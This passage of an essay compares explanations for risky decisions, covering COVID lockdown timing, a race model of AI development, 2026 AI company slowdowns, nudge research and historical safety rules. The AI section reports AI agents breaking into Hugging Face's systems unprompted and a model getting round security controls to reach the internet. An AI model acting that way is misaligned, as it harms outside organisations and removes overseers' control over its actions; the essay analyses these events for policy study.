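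The comparison is imperfect because the four governments were not independent. The inquiry found the other three too reliant on London, and all four drew on the same scientists. This suggests that the shared advice mattered, and it was poor for reasons that had little to do with anyone's character. Until about 18 March, SAGE thought that infections were doubling every five to seven days. By 23 March, it thought they were doubling every three to four. Waiting a week would roughly double the epidemic on the first estimate and quadruple it on the second, and Britain had too few tests to know which was right. According to *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* (Pym, 2025), containment had failed by 12 March, but the experts didn't advise a change because they didn't know how far the virus had spread.

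Whitty also did not want the United Kingdom to be the first country to give up on containment, and preferred to wait for the World Health Organization. In Granovetter's terms, his threshold was above zero, meaning that he would act only after others had. His motive resembles the fear of a false alarm in *Crying wolf*. But a chief medical officer might also reasonably think that he has probably missed something if nobody else has moved, and if every country's advisers reason that way, they all wait.

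Psychology is more likely to explain why most Western governments did very little in February 2020 than why countries fared differently. People tend to imagine steady growth when cases are doubling. Joris Lammers and colleagues showed in March 2020 that Americans underestimated the epidemic's growth in this way, and that correcting the mistake made them more supportive of distancing. An error this common could have delayed many governments at once.

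Difficulty picturing exponential growth cannot be the whole reason, because Taiwanese and South Korean officials presumably find it just as hard, and they acted within weeks. Taiwan had created a central command for epidemics after SARS in 2003. South Korea had changed its law after an outbreak of MERS in 2015 so that laboratories could use new tests without the usual approval. Each country had responded to a frightening outbreak with institutional changes that worked in 2020 without requiring officials to have good intuitions. Social science therefore explains the early gap between these countries and Britain much better than psychology does.

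Johnson himself matters more in the autumn. On 21 September 2020 SAGE listed a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown first among its options. By then Britain was testing far more people than in March, though still too few to meet demand, and the harm from locking down late was already clear. Northern Ireland brought in strict measures in mid-October, and Wales did so on 23 October. Johnson refused until the end of October, then ordered a lockdown of England from 5 November. The governments faced the same virus and had much the same advice but chose differently, and Johnson's repeated changes of mind are an obvious part of the reason.

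Johnson's chancellor, Rishi Sunak, and many Conservative MPs opposed a circuit-breaker, so another Conservative prime minister might also have waited. The Treasury in London controlled the money that paid people to stay at home. When Drakeford asked it to bring forward its new wage scheme to cover the Welsh lockdown, it refused, and it extended the more generous existing scheme only once England was closing too. The Welsh government could therefore close businesses when it chose, but pay for their workers depended on when Johnson decided to lock down England.

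## What explains decisions about advanced AI?

Advanced AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so researchers cannot compare death tolls across countries. They have to explain decisions instead. A few companies and governments make the important ones: how fast to train new models, how carefully to test them and when to hold one back. Until 2026, researchers had more theory than evidence about these decisions.

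### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

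A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that then cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about one point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. The cut also creates a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. So it makes the cut, and its rival does the same. As safety falls, winning is worth less because the AI is less likely to work. At a safety of 0.5, another cut gains a team 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005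 and loses it 0.005, so both stop cutting. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

For *n* teams, the same reasoning gives

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if the result is above 1. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2, because each team would win only a fifth of the time anyway and so risks less by cutting.

The race becomes more dangerous if the teams know one another's capabilities, because the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.3. If it chose a higher level, the second team could gain by cutting enough precautions to overtake it. The average lead between two teams is one third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds.

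| Chance of disaster when *µ* = 1 | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

No team in this model misjudges anything, yet the race leaves all of them worse off, as in any collective action problem. Psychology could still matter, because the danger depends heavily on enmity between the teams. A chief executive may despise a rival or fear a foreign government. Enmity may also come from a market in which the winner takes nearly all the profits, and both sources have the same effect in the model.

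Some of the assumptions may make the race seem more dangerous than it is. These are that precautions always slow a team down, that the first AI ends the race, and that no customer, employee or regulator rewards a team for taking care.

### Risk from structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, made a broader argument without mathematics. Analysts usually sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and so on a malicious user or a careless engineer. They added *structural risk*, which comes from the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions.

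Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways in 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped to turn defensive decisions into a world war, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that in such a situation, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. It may be more useful to ask what made the situation so dangerous than what triggered the disaster.

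AI can also change the structure. If it helps one state track another's missile submarines, the second state may escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate, even if no AI system malfunctions. The structure can also influence how companies build AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and commentators first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

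Uber is an imperfect example, because a single person could have prevented the death. American investigators later found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, though they also criticised Uber's safety culture. The structural argument is stronger for the industry as a whole, where a company whose cars brake too often may lose the market to one whose cars do not.

It is also unclear which risks count as structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post that draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, treats structure as a matter of degree. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. The word is therefore convenient for executives, who can blame competition for a decision they were free to make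 differently.

### How people judge the danger

A psychologist would look for errors in how people estimate the risk. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Zoé Roy-Stang and Jim Davies, cognitive scientists at Carleton University in Canada, review possible errors of this kind. One is the *availability heuristic*, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. No one can recall an example of human extinction, so developers and ministers may underestimate the danger. Another is *base rate neglect*, which means giving too little weight to how often similar events have happened. For example, a team may expect its safety project to succeed without considering how many similar projects have failed.

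These biases do not all push people's judgments in the same direction. Someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overrate the danger because of the same availability heuristic. People also tend to believe claims they hear repeatedly, whether headlines about extinction or a company's assurances that its product is safe. Roy-Stang and Davies chose biases from existing lists that seemed relevant to AI, and they mostly suggest experiments on AI decisions without reporting any. Their review is a useful set of hypotheses but does not show that biases caused any particular decision.

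Surveys of AI researchers provide somewhat better evidence. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 of them in late 2023. The median date they gave for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but for machines being able to do every occupation it was 2116. The questions are so similar that a gap of 69 years can hardly reflect settled beliefs. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field reported in 2025, the least worried participants were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Ignorance may have made them less worried, or they may have read little about the danger because they already considered it unreal.

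The heads of the leading AI companies appear to have recognized the danger. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and they continued to develop AI. Elon Musk signed an open letter that year calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and a few months later he announced his own AI company, xAI.

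The race model explains this easily, since its teams knowingly build dangerous systems. Amodei (2026) offers another explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He believes that the risk depends heavily on developers' choices, and that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by taking part carefully. He may be right, but this is a convenient belief for the founder of an AI company. Selection also matters, even if nobody's reasoning is biased. People who think that no company can build advanced AI safely seldom start one, so founders will be more optimistic than informed people in general. This is close to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several actors decides for everyone.

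### Does public opinion move AI policy?

The public is less optimistic about AI than experts are. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 56% of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. Gallup found the same year that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

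The United States had no strict federal law by then, as it presumably would have if public opinion controlled policy. But opinion may have helped to stop a law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar the states from regulating AI for ten years. Polls found that most voters disliked the idea, and in July the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The vote is weaker evidence of public influence than it seems, because governors and state attorneys general from both parties had also objected to losing their powers. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws, though there was no sign that the public had changed its mind.

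California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, although polls suggested that most Californians supported it, and signed another in 2025. Public opinion had changed little between the two decisions. But the second bill was milder, mainly requiring companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Anthropic endorsed it. Support from part of the industry therefore explains the change better than public opinion does, though Newsom may also have learned from the first attempt.

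Public opinion may still influence AI policy. The research on communicating AI risk described earlier found that elites dominate policy on issues the public seldom thinks about, and in 2026 people began to think about AI much more. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto), a commentary on the events of September, describes how safety concerns went mainstream after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported at the end of November that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. If a federal law follows, it will be a better test of whether the public can change AI policy than any in 2025. Researchers would still have to separate the public's influence from the companies', because by November some companies were also asking for legislation.

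### What the companies and the government did in 2026

On 24 February, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not meet them. The new policy dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

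In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei later linked to it when he used the same phrase. Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being told to attack it. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on 12 September for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he feared that a more capable group of agents behaving as they had in July could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

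- Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk supported the call but thought research was unlikely to slow and companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Three days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta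 had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

A cascade this fast looks like Granovetter's crowd, in which each person acts once enough others have. But a company gives up very little by making a public endorsement, so an endorsement is weaker evidence of its threshold than a halt in training would be. OpenAI halted training of its most powerful models later in September, after one of them got round security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI then shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

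The American government did not require any of this. Alberto writes that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Chinese commentators treated Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor could reveal that a company was cutting corners, but the company would pay no fine, so the accord does little to change the incentives in the race model.

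Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had postponed until at least January its next round of *pre-training*, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz reports that he stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

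### Similar competition, different decisions

These companies competed for many of the same customers, engineers and investors, but they acted differently. Anthropic was the first to promise to admit evaluators, and OpenAI followed. Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown. OpenAI's pauses came after security failures, while Anthropic delayed training in November without a new security failure. Competition alone should have made the companies behave more similarly, so their leaders or cultures may well have made a difference.

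Their positions in the race also differed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for a slower pace, and doubts that the industry should police itself even if his concern is genuine. A slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead, while a company that is behind, as Meta arguably was, might never catch up. In the race model, too, a team with a larger lead chooses more safety, even if the people running it are no kinder or wiser.

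Caution may also help a company compete. Amodei writes that he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that almost every time those companies became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and it contradicts the race model's assumption that precautions only slow a team down. His account is hardly impartial, but it has some independent support. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticises Anthropic's February decision but credits its original policy with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own policies, which California and New York then partly turned into law. So one company's choice changed the structure in which the others worked.

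Amodei's influence on Anthropic's decisions is nearly impossible to separate from the company's. Studies of the chief-executive effect compare successive executives at the same company, but Amodei has led Anthropic since he co-founded it. Its decisions could also reflect its status as a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit, or its recruitment of people who wanted to work somewhere cautious.

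OpenAI did briefly change leaders. Its board used its formal authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he returned within five days. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and many were also about to sell shares at a high price, so psychology and structure are hard to separate even in this episode.

The presidency offers a cleaner comparison, because the president changed while the office and the rivalry with China stayed much the same. In 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in 2025. International competition cannot explain that reversal. The president's beliefs might explain it, but so might his party, donors or advisers.

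### One company, two directions

Anthropic had the same chief executive when it dropped its pledge in February and when it delayed training in November, so his fixed traits cannot explain the change. In February the company cited competitors, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to them. The news site Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. This closely resembles the race model, where the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

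But a company's stated reason may not be its real one. Any AI company can cite competition as a respectable excuse for dropping a burdensome promise. Anthropic may also have found the old policy hard to apply. According to thezvi's summary of Anthropic's account, the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were. A company that doubts its own thresholds has a reason to abandon them even without competitors.

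If competition was the reason in February, it is puzzling that Anthropic slowed down in November, when its rivals were still in the race. Its lead may have grown, which would fit the race model. Altman's support may have persuaded Amodei that Anthropic would not be alone. Or the events of the summer may have changed his beliefs about the danger, as he says they did. That would be a psychological explanation, although those events happened to the whole industry.

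Money may also have mattered. Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, so it could afford a delay better than in February. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes the timing of the sale. It also reports that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. The slowdown was a real sacrifice, but a far smaller one than a complete halt would have been.

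The length of the delays may be more revealing than the reasons for them. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, and Anthropic postponed pre-training by at least six. No leading company announced a year-long stop. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, a concern that would count as high enmity in the race model. Competition probably limits how long any company is willing to wait, while its leaders have some freedom to decide whether and when to wait. However, Anthropic may think six weeks is all it needs, and Amodei has said he will extend the delay if progress on security is too slow.

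### Did companies get used to warning signs?

Sociologists who study organisations offer an explanation that goes beyond competition and one leader's judgment. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on an unusually cold morning in January 1986, although engineers had warned against it. Rubber seals in a booster rocket failed, and all seven astronauts died.

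Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people believed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Engineers had seen damage to the seals since 1981. Each time, they analysed it, judged it an acceptable risk and recorded their reasons, and the next flight usually returned safely. Damage that would have alarmed them at the beginning became an expected part of flying the shuttle. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. Budgets and schedules influenced decisions through a shared understanding of what was normal, which new employees learned from their colleagues.

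The incident of July 2026 would fit Vaughan's theory only if people at OpenAI had seen earlier signs that agents were exceeding their instructions, and had accepted more of this behaviour each time nothing serious happened. There are hints of such a pattern across the industry. KTVU lists later disclosures by Anthropic, Google and Meta that their models had also broken into other organisations during tests. Google's cases dated from May, but it disclosed them only in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. Meta attributed its case to a "misconfiguration", which makes it sound like a local fault rather than a warning about the technology.

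These hints do not establish normalisation. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs after the July incident became public. NASA's engineers had seen the damaged seals and explained them away, whereas Anthropic apparently had not noticed anything wrong. That suggests poor monitoring, which needs a different remedy. An investigation of the July incident by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concentrated on the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. That evidence cannot show what OpenAI's staff had come to regard as normal. Vaughan, by contrast, had thousands of pages of internal documents and interviews, including those from an official investigation.

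Later events fit the theory poorly. NASA launched despite its engineers' objections, whereas OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when its researchers objected. Amodei urged every company to act as if the July incident had been its own, which is nearly the opposite of treating it as routine. But a company may be unusually alert just after an embarrassing failure, and Vaughan's theory concerns years of apparent success. It would fit better if the companies relaxed their controls again after a quiet 2027.

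### The coordination gap

Even a company that notices every warning may not know how other companies will respond. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies have planned much more carefully to prevent disasters than to respond to them together. Their policies specify which test results would lead a company to strengthen its own safeguards, but include little about what the company would do if, for example, a rival's model copied itself to outside computers or a cyberattack disabled the safety systems of biological laboratories.

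Mengesha argues that companies plan less for emergencies than would be best for everyone, mainly because of their incentives. If a company pays for emergency staff or agrees to halt a product when certain warning signs appear, society benefits but the company bears the cost. The company also loses room to bargain with regulators and competitors, because a precise promise is harder to reinterpret than a vague one. Mengesha notes that Anthropic can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without them. This is a clear rule for responding to a competitor, but it makes a dangerous situation worse by relaxing precautions.

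He cites climate games like those described earlier as evidence, and writes that cooperation collapses when players are uncertain where the threshold is or what crossing it would do. Barrett and Dannenberg's results support only the part about where the threshold is, but that part is more important here because nobody knows which capability would make a model impossible to control.

Mengesha proposes that a public authority run a registry where companies and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would then do and what resources it would commit. An organisation that ignored its own trigger could forfeit a bond. Without such penalties, the registry might fill with vague promises, although Mengesha thinks transparency alone could help a good deal.

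The events of 2026 give the diagnosis some support. According to KTVU, Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. A shared procedure might have shortened the delay, although tracing an attack always takes time. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman acknowledge that the September pause put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and that the company made such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals applied.

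## Which approach offers better means of changing decisions?

Under a shared safety standard, each AI company would know what its rivals were doing, but somebody would first have to persuade several companies or a legislature to adopt one.

Suppose a country has a 1% chance each year of a catastrophic leak from a laboratory. A licensing law would cut that risk by 0.5 percentage points but has only a 2% chance of passing, so its expected benefit is 0.01 points. Better staff training would cut the risk by just 0.02 points, but there is an 80% chance that laboratories will adopt it, so its expected benefit is 0.016 points. Training therefore has the larger expected benefit, although the law would reduce the risk by 25 times as much if it passed. If psychologists found a way of presenting the law that raised its chance of passing to 5%, that would add 0.015 points to its expected benefit, nearly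 as much as the training offers. The comparison therefore depends on a measure's chance of adoption as well as its effect, and researchers have measured effects far more often than chances of adoption.

### The case against the i-frame

In practice, i-frame policy often means *nudges*, which change how a choice is presented but leave people free to choose and barely affect the cost of any option. An employer who enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out is nudging them, and so is an electricity company that shows customers how much their neighbours use. Chater and Loewenstein (2023) argue in *The i-frame and the s-frame* that behavioural scientists, themselves included, were wrong to hope that such measures could replace taxes and regulation.

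Chater and Loewenstein begin with the causes of obesity, which researchers often blame on *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate pleasure. But obesity differs greatly between countries and decades, there is no sign that present bias differs in the same way, and migrants often take on the obesity levels of their new home. This is a strong argument about why places differ, but it doesn't show what would help, because a weakness that everyone shares might still be treatable. On what would help, Chater and Loewenstein rely on disappointing results, such as people regaining weight after researchers stopped paying them to lose it.

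The more serious charge is that behavioural scientists unintentionally helped companies that opposed regulation. In the early 2000s the oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal "carbon footprint", and nearly 300,000 people completed its calculator in 2004. Chater and Loewenstein find a similar pattern in food, pensions, plastics and other industries. Companies pay for campaigns about personal responsibility and lobby against taxes and rules, while behavioural scientists supply remedies that achieve little. Chater and Loewenstein think the lobbying shows that companies know taxes and rules would be more effective. But a company will also fight a useless rule if it is expensive, so the lobbying is better evidence that a rule would cost the company money than that it would work. Chater and Loewenstein document the campaigns well, but they don't measure how much any nudge delayed a law.

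*The real world of policymaking*, a commentary on their article, calls it "a lawyer's brief". The commentary also usefully distinguishes a policy's target from its tool. A government can nudge companies, for instance by making them disclose their emissions, and this may change the whole system. It can also impose a mandate on individuals, such as a seat belt law. California's 2025 AI law relies mainly on disclosure, a fairly light tool, but its targets are very powerful, so evidence about leaflets for households is a poor guide to its effect.

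### How much do nudges achieve?

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudges in academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, from two of the largest American *nudge units*, teams that apply behavioural research to public services. The average nudge in the journals raised take-up of a service or action by 8.7 percentage points. In the nudge units' trials, the average rise was 1.4 points, an 8% increase from a baseline of about 17.5%.

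About 70% of the gap comes from *publication bias*, because positive results are more likely to reach a journal than disappointing ones. Without it, the average academic nudge would have shown an increase in take-up of roughly 3.6 points. Most forecasters whom DellaVigna and Linos surveyed overestimated the units' results, but people who worked on nudges professionally predicted them almost perfectly. An effect of 1.4 points may still be worth having, since a letter to ten million people that achieved it would change what 140,000 of them did, at little cost.

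The largest review of nudging (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who received a nudge has about a 62% chance of doing better than one who did not. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the figures and found an average of 0.04, or a 51% chance.

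| Type of nudge | Average before correction | Average after correction | Is there evidence against an average effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | Strong |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | Moderate |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | Undecided |
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | Undecided |

For nudges as a whole, the data in Maier and colleagues' letter fit a small average effect about as well as no effect, so the letter does not prove that nudges do nothing, though its title is easy to misread that way. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11, with weak evidence that it was real. They also found large differences between nudges, so some may work well even if the average one does not.

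Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a re-analysis from September, disputes the correction. Of the effects Mertens and colleagues collected, 91% were positive. The correction assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so if the centre is near zero, the results of many harmful nudges must have gone unpublished. But perhaps most nudges help slightly and a few help a lot. The data cannot show which account is right.

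This objection is sound, but the alternative Replication Index offers is less convincing. Its average of 0.37 includes only the positive effects. If the true effects followed a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive half would still average 0.40. A ministry can't use only the nudges that work unless it knows in advance which ones they are.

A newer study of climate measures, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026), is more discouraging. It re-analysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies in which researchers tried to change people's behaviour without payments or penalties. The average effect was 0.09 standard deviations before correction for bias and zero afterwards. Small studies tend to report larger effects, and when Hardaker and colleagues dropped the corrections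 that treat this pattern as a sign of bias, the evidence became inconclusive. They think incentives look more promising, but they did not test any.

### Can a weak remedy weaken support for a strong one?

A nudge that achieves little could still do harm if it makes people less willing to support a tax or a law, an effect known as *crowding out*. Chater and Loewenstein rely heavily on six experiments that Loewenstein and two colleagues published in 2019. In the first, 70% of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only policy available, but only 55% did when they could also adopt a nudge that signed households up for green electricity, even though they could choose both. A nudge about pensions did not reduce support for the tax, so people apparently saw the green nudge as a partial substitute.

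One of the six experiments involved 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy. The carbon tax had the support of 76% when the researchers asked about it first, but 59% when they asked about the nudge first. In the last experiment, the researchers told some participants how little the nudge would achieve. Of these participants, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who heard about the nudge without this information. Support for the nudge hardly changed. Telling people how little a small remedy would achieve may therefore prevent much of the loss of support for larger ones.

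*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) studied 303 Iranians, 308 Australian students and a further 624 Australians. Participants rated lists made up mostly or entirely of either individual or systemic measures. Which list they saw made no detectable difference to their support for systemic policies or to how much responsibility they assigned to the government. *Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues) had found that individual measures distracted people from systemic ones, but its participants also had to think up policies of their own, which may have kept the measures they had just read about in their minds.

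Another possible reason for the conflict is that the 2019 experiments paired one nudge with one tax, which makes it easy to treat the nudge as an excuse for skipping the tax. Long lists of measures may not have that effect. All these studies measured opinions, and none followed a bill through a legislature. The commentary that criticised Chater and Loewenstein calls the crowd-out effect "nonexistent", which is too strong. But when an industry spends heavily to defeat a tax, its lobbying is a more likely reason for the defeat than a nudge.

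Individual measures might even build support for systemic ones. Cass Sunstein argues that health warnings on cigarette packets can increase support for smoking bans, and Chater and Loewenstein accept the point. Ghasemi and colleagues cite a similar argument from Michael Hallsworth of the Behavioural Insights Team, originally the British government's nudge unit. He argues that one can design individual measures to make people readier for systemic ones, which need public trust and cooperation to succeed. Raimi (2022), who thinks crowding out does happen, recommends promoting only a few effective behaviours that resemble the desired policy, describing their benefits accurately and presenting them as steps towards a larger goal.

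### Do rules pass the same test?

Chater and Loewenstein present tobacco as a success for the s-frame. About half of Americans smoked in the mid-twentieth century and fewer than 15% do now, after decades of taxes, smoking bans and lawsuits. Australia once had lower retirement savings than the United States, but became one of the countries best prepared for retirement after it made contributions compulsory. Both changes are far larger than a typical nudge produces. But no government assigned the reforms at random, and the campaign against tobacco also included i-frame measures, such as a famous report and many warnings.

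Governments can seldom change the rules for a random half of the population, so Chater and Loewenstein recommend comparing places that adopted a reform at different times, or people just above and below an eligibility threshold. They admit that many systemic policies fail or backfire. A list of famous reforms has something like publication bias, because people remember the ones that worked. A fair comparison with nudges would have to include every law a government passed, including those that achieved nothing.

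Two reforms meant to prevent catastrophes show how difficult the evidence can be. The first is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These gases, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. Later amendments turned the limits into a ban, every member of the United Nations ratified the treaty, and CFC production almost ended.

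It is less clear that the treaty caused this. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made most of the early cuts anyway, out of self-interest. Estimates from the time support their argument. The Environmental Protection Agency expected the cuts to cost the United States about $21 billion and to bring it benefits worth more than $1 trillion, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. The United States therefore did not face a collective action problem.

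Other evidence suggests that the rules did matter. DuPont, the largest producer, scaled back its search for substitutes around 1981, when regulation seemed unlikely, and revived it in 1986, when regulation seemed likely. The best evidence comes from a violation of the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell again. Some manufacturers evidently still wanted to use the gas 25 years after the treaty, so the ban must have been restraining others like them.

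Governments gave up little politically by joining the Montreal Protocol. A few companies made most of the CFCs, they could profit from substitutes, and American producers wanted foreign rivals to face the same limits. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members agreed to pay poorer ones for the cost of switching. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and the link between ozone loss and skin cancer probably made the danger easier to imagine. Even so, newspapers reported in 1987 that the American interior secretary, Donald Hodel, favoured hats, sunglasses and sun cream over a treaty, though he said they had misrepresented him. An agreement to slow down AI would also involve only a few producers, but they have no safe substitute to sell, and the leading country might give up much more.

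The second reform concerns control of nuclear weapons. A *permissive action link* is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without a code from a higher authority. The *two-person rule* forbids anyone to handle or launch a weapon alone. In late 1960, members of the US Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

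Nobody has detonated an American nuclear weapon without authority, either before or after code locks were fitted, so comparing outcomes gives no evidence that the locks work. But engineers can test the locks without waiting for a catastrophe, by trying to arm a locked weapon without the code. If they fail, a thief or a rogue officer would probably fail too. Such tests give weaker evidence for the two-person rule, because two officers may share the same false belief, or one may defer to the other.

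Military officers objected that a lock might jam or the code might not arrive during a war. The locks were easier to justify in Europe, where the worry was about allies, than on weapons that only Americans handled. The US Navy's missile submarines did not need a code from outside until the 1990s. Britain's Royal Navy resisted similar controls, arguing that it was wrong to suggest senior officers might disobey orders. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that entering a code would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the rule existed for years without giving much protection, because the people who had to apply it did not accept it.

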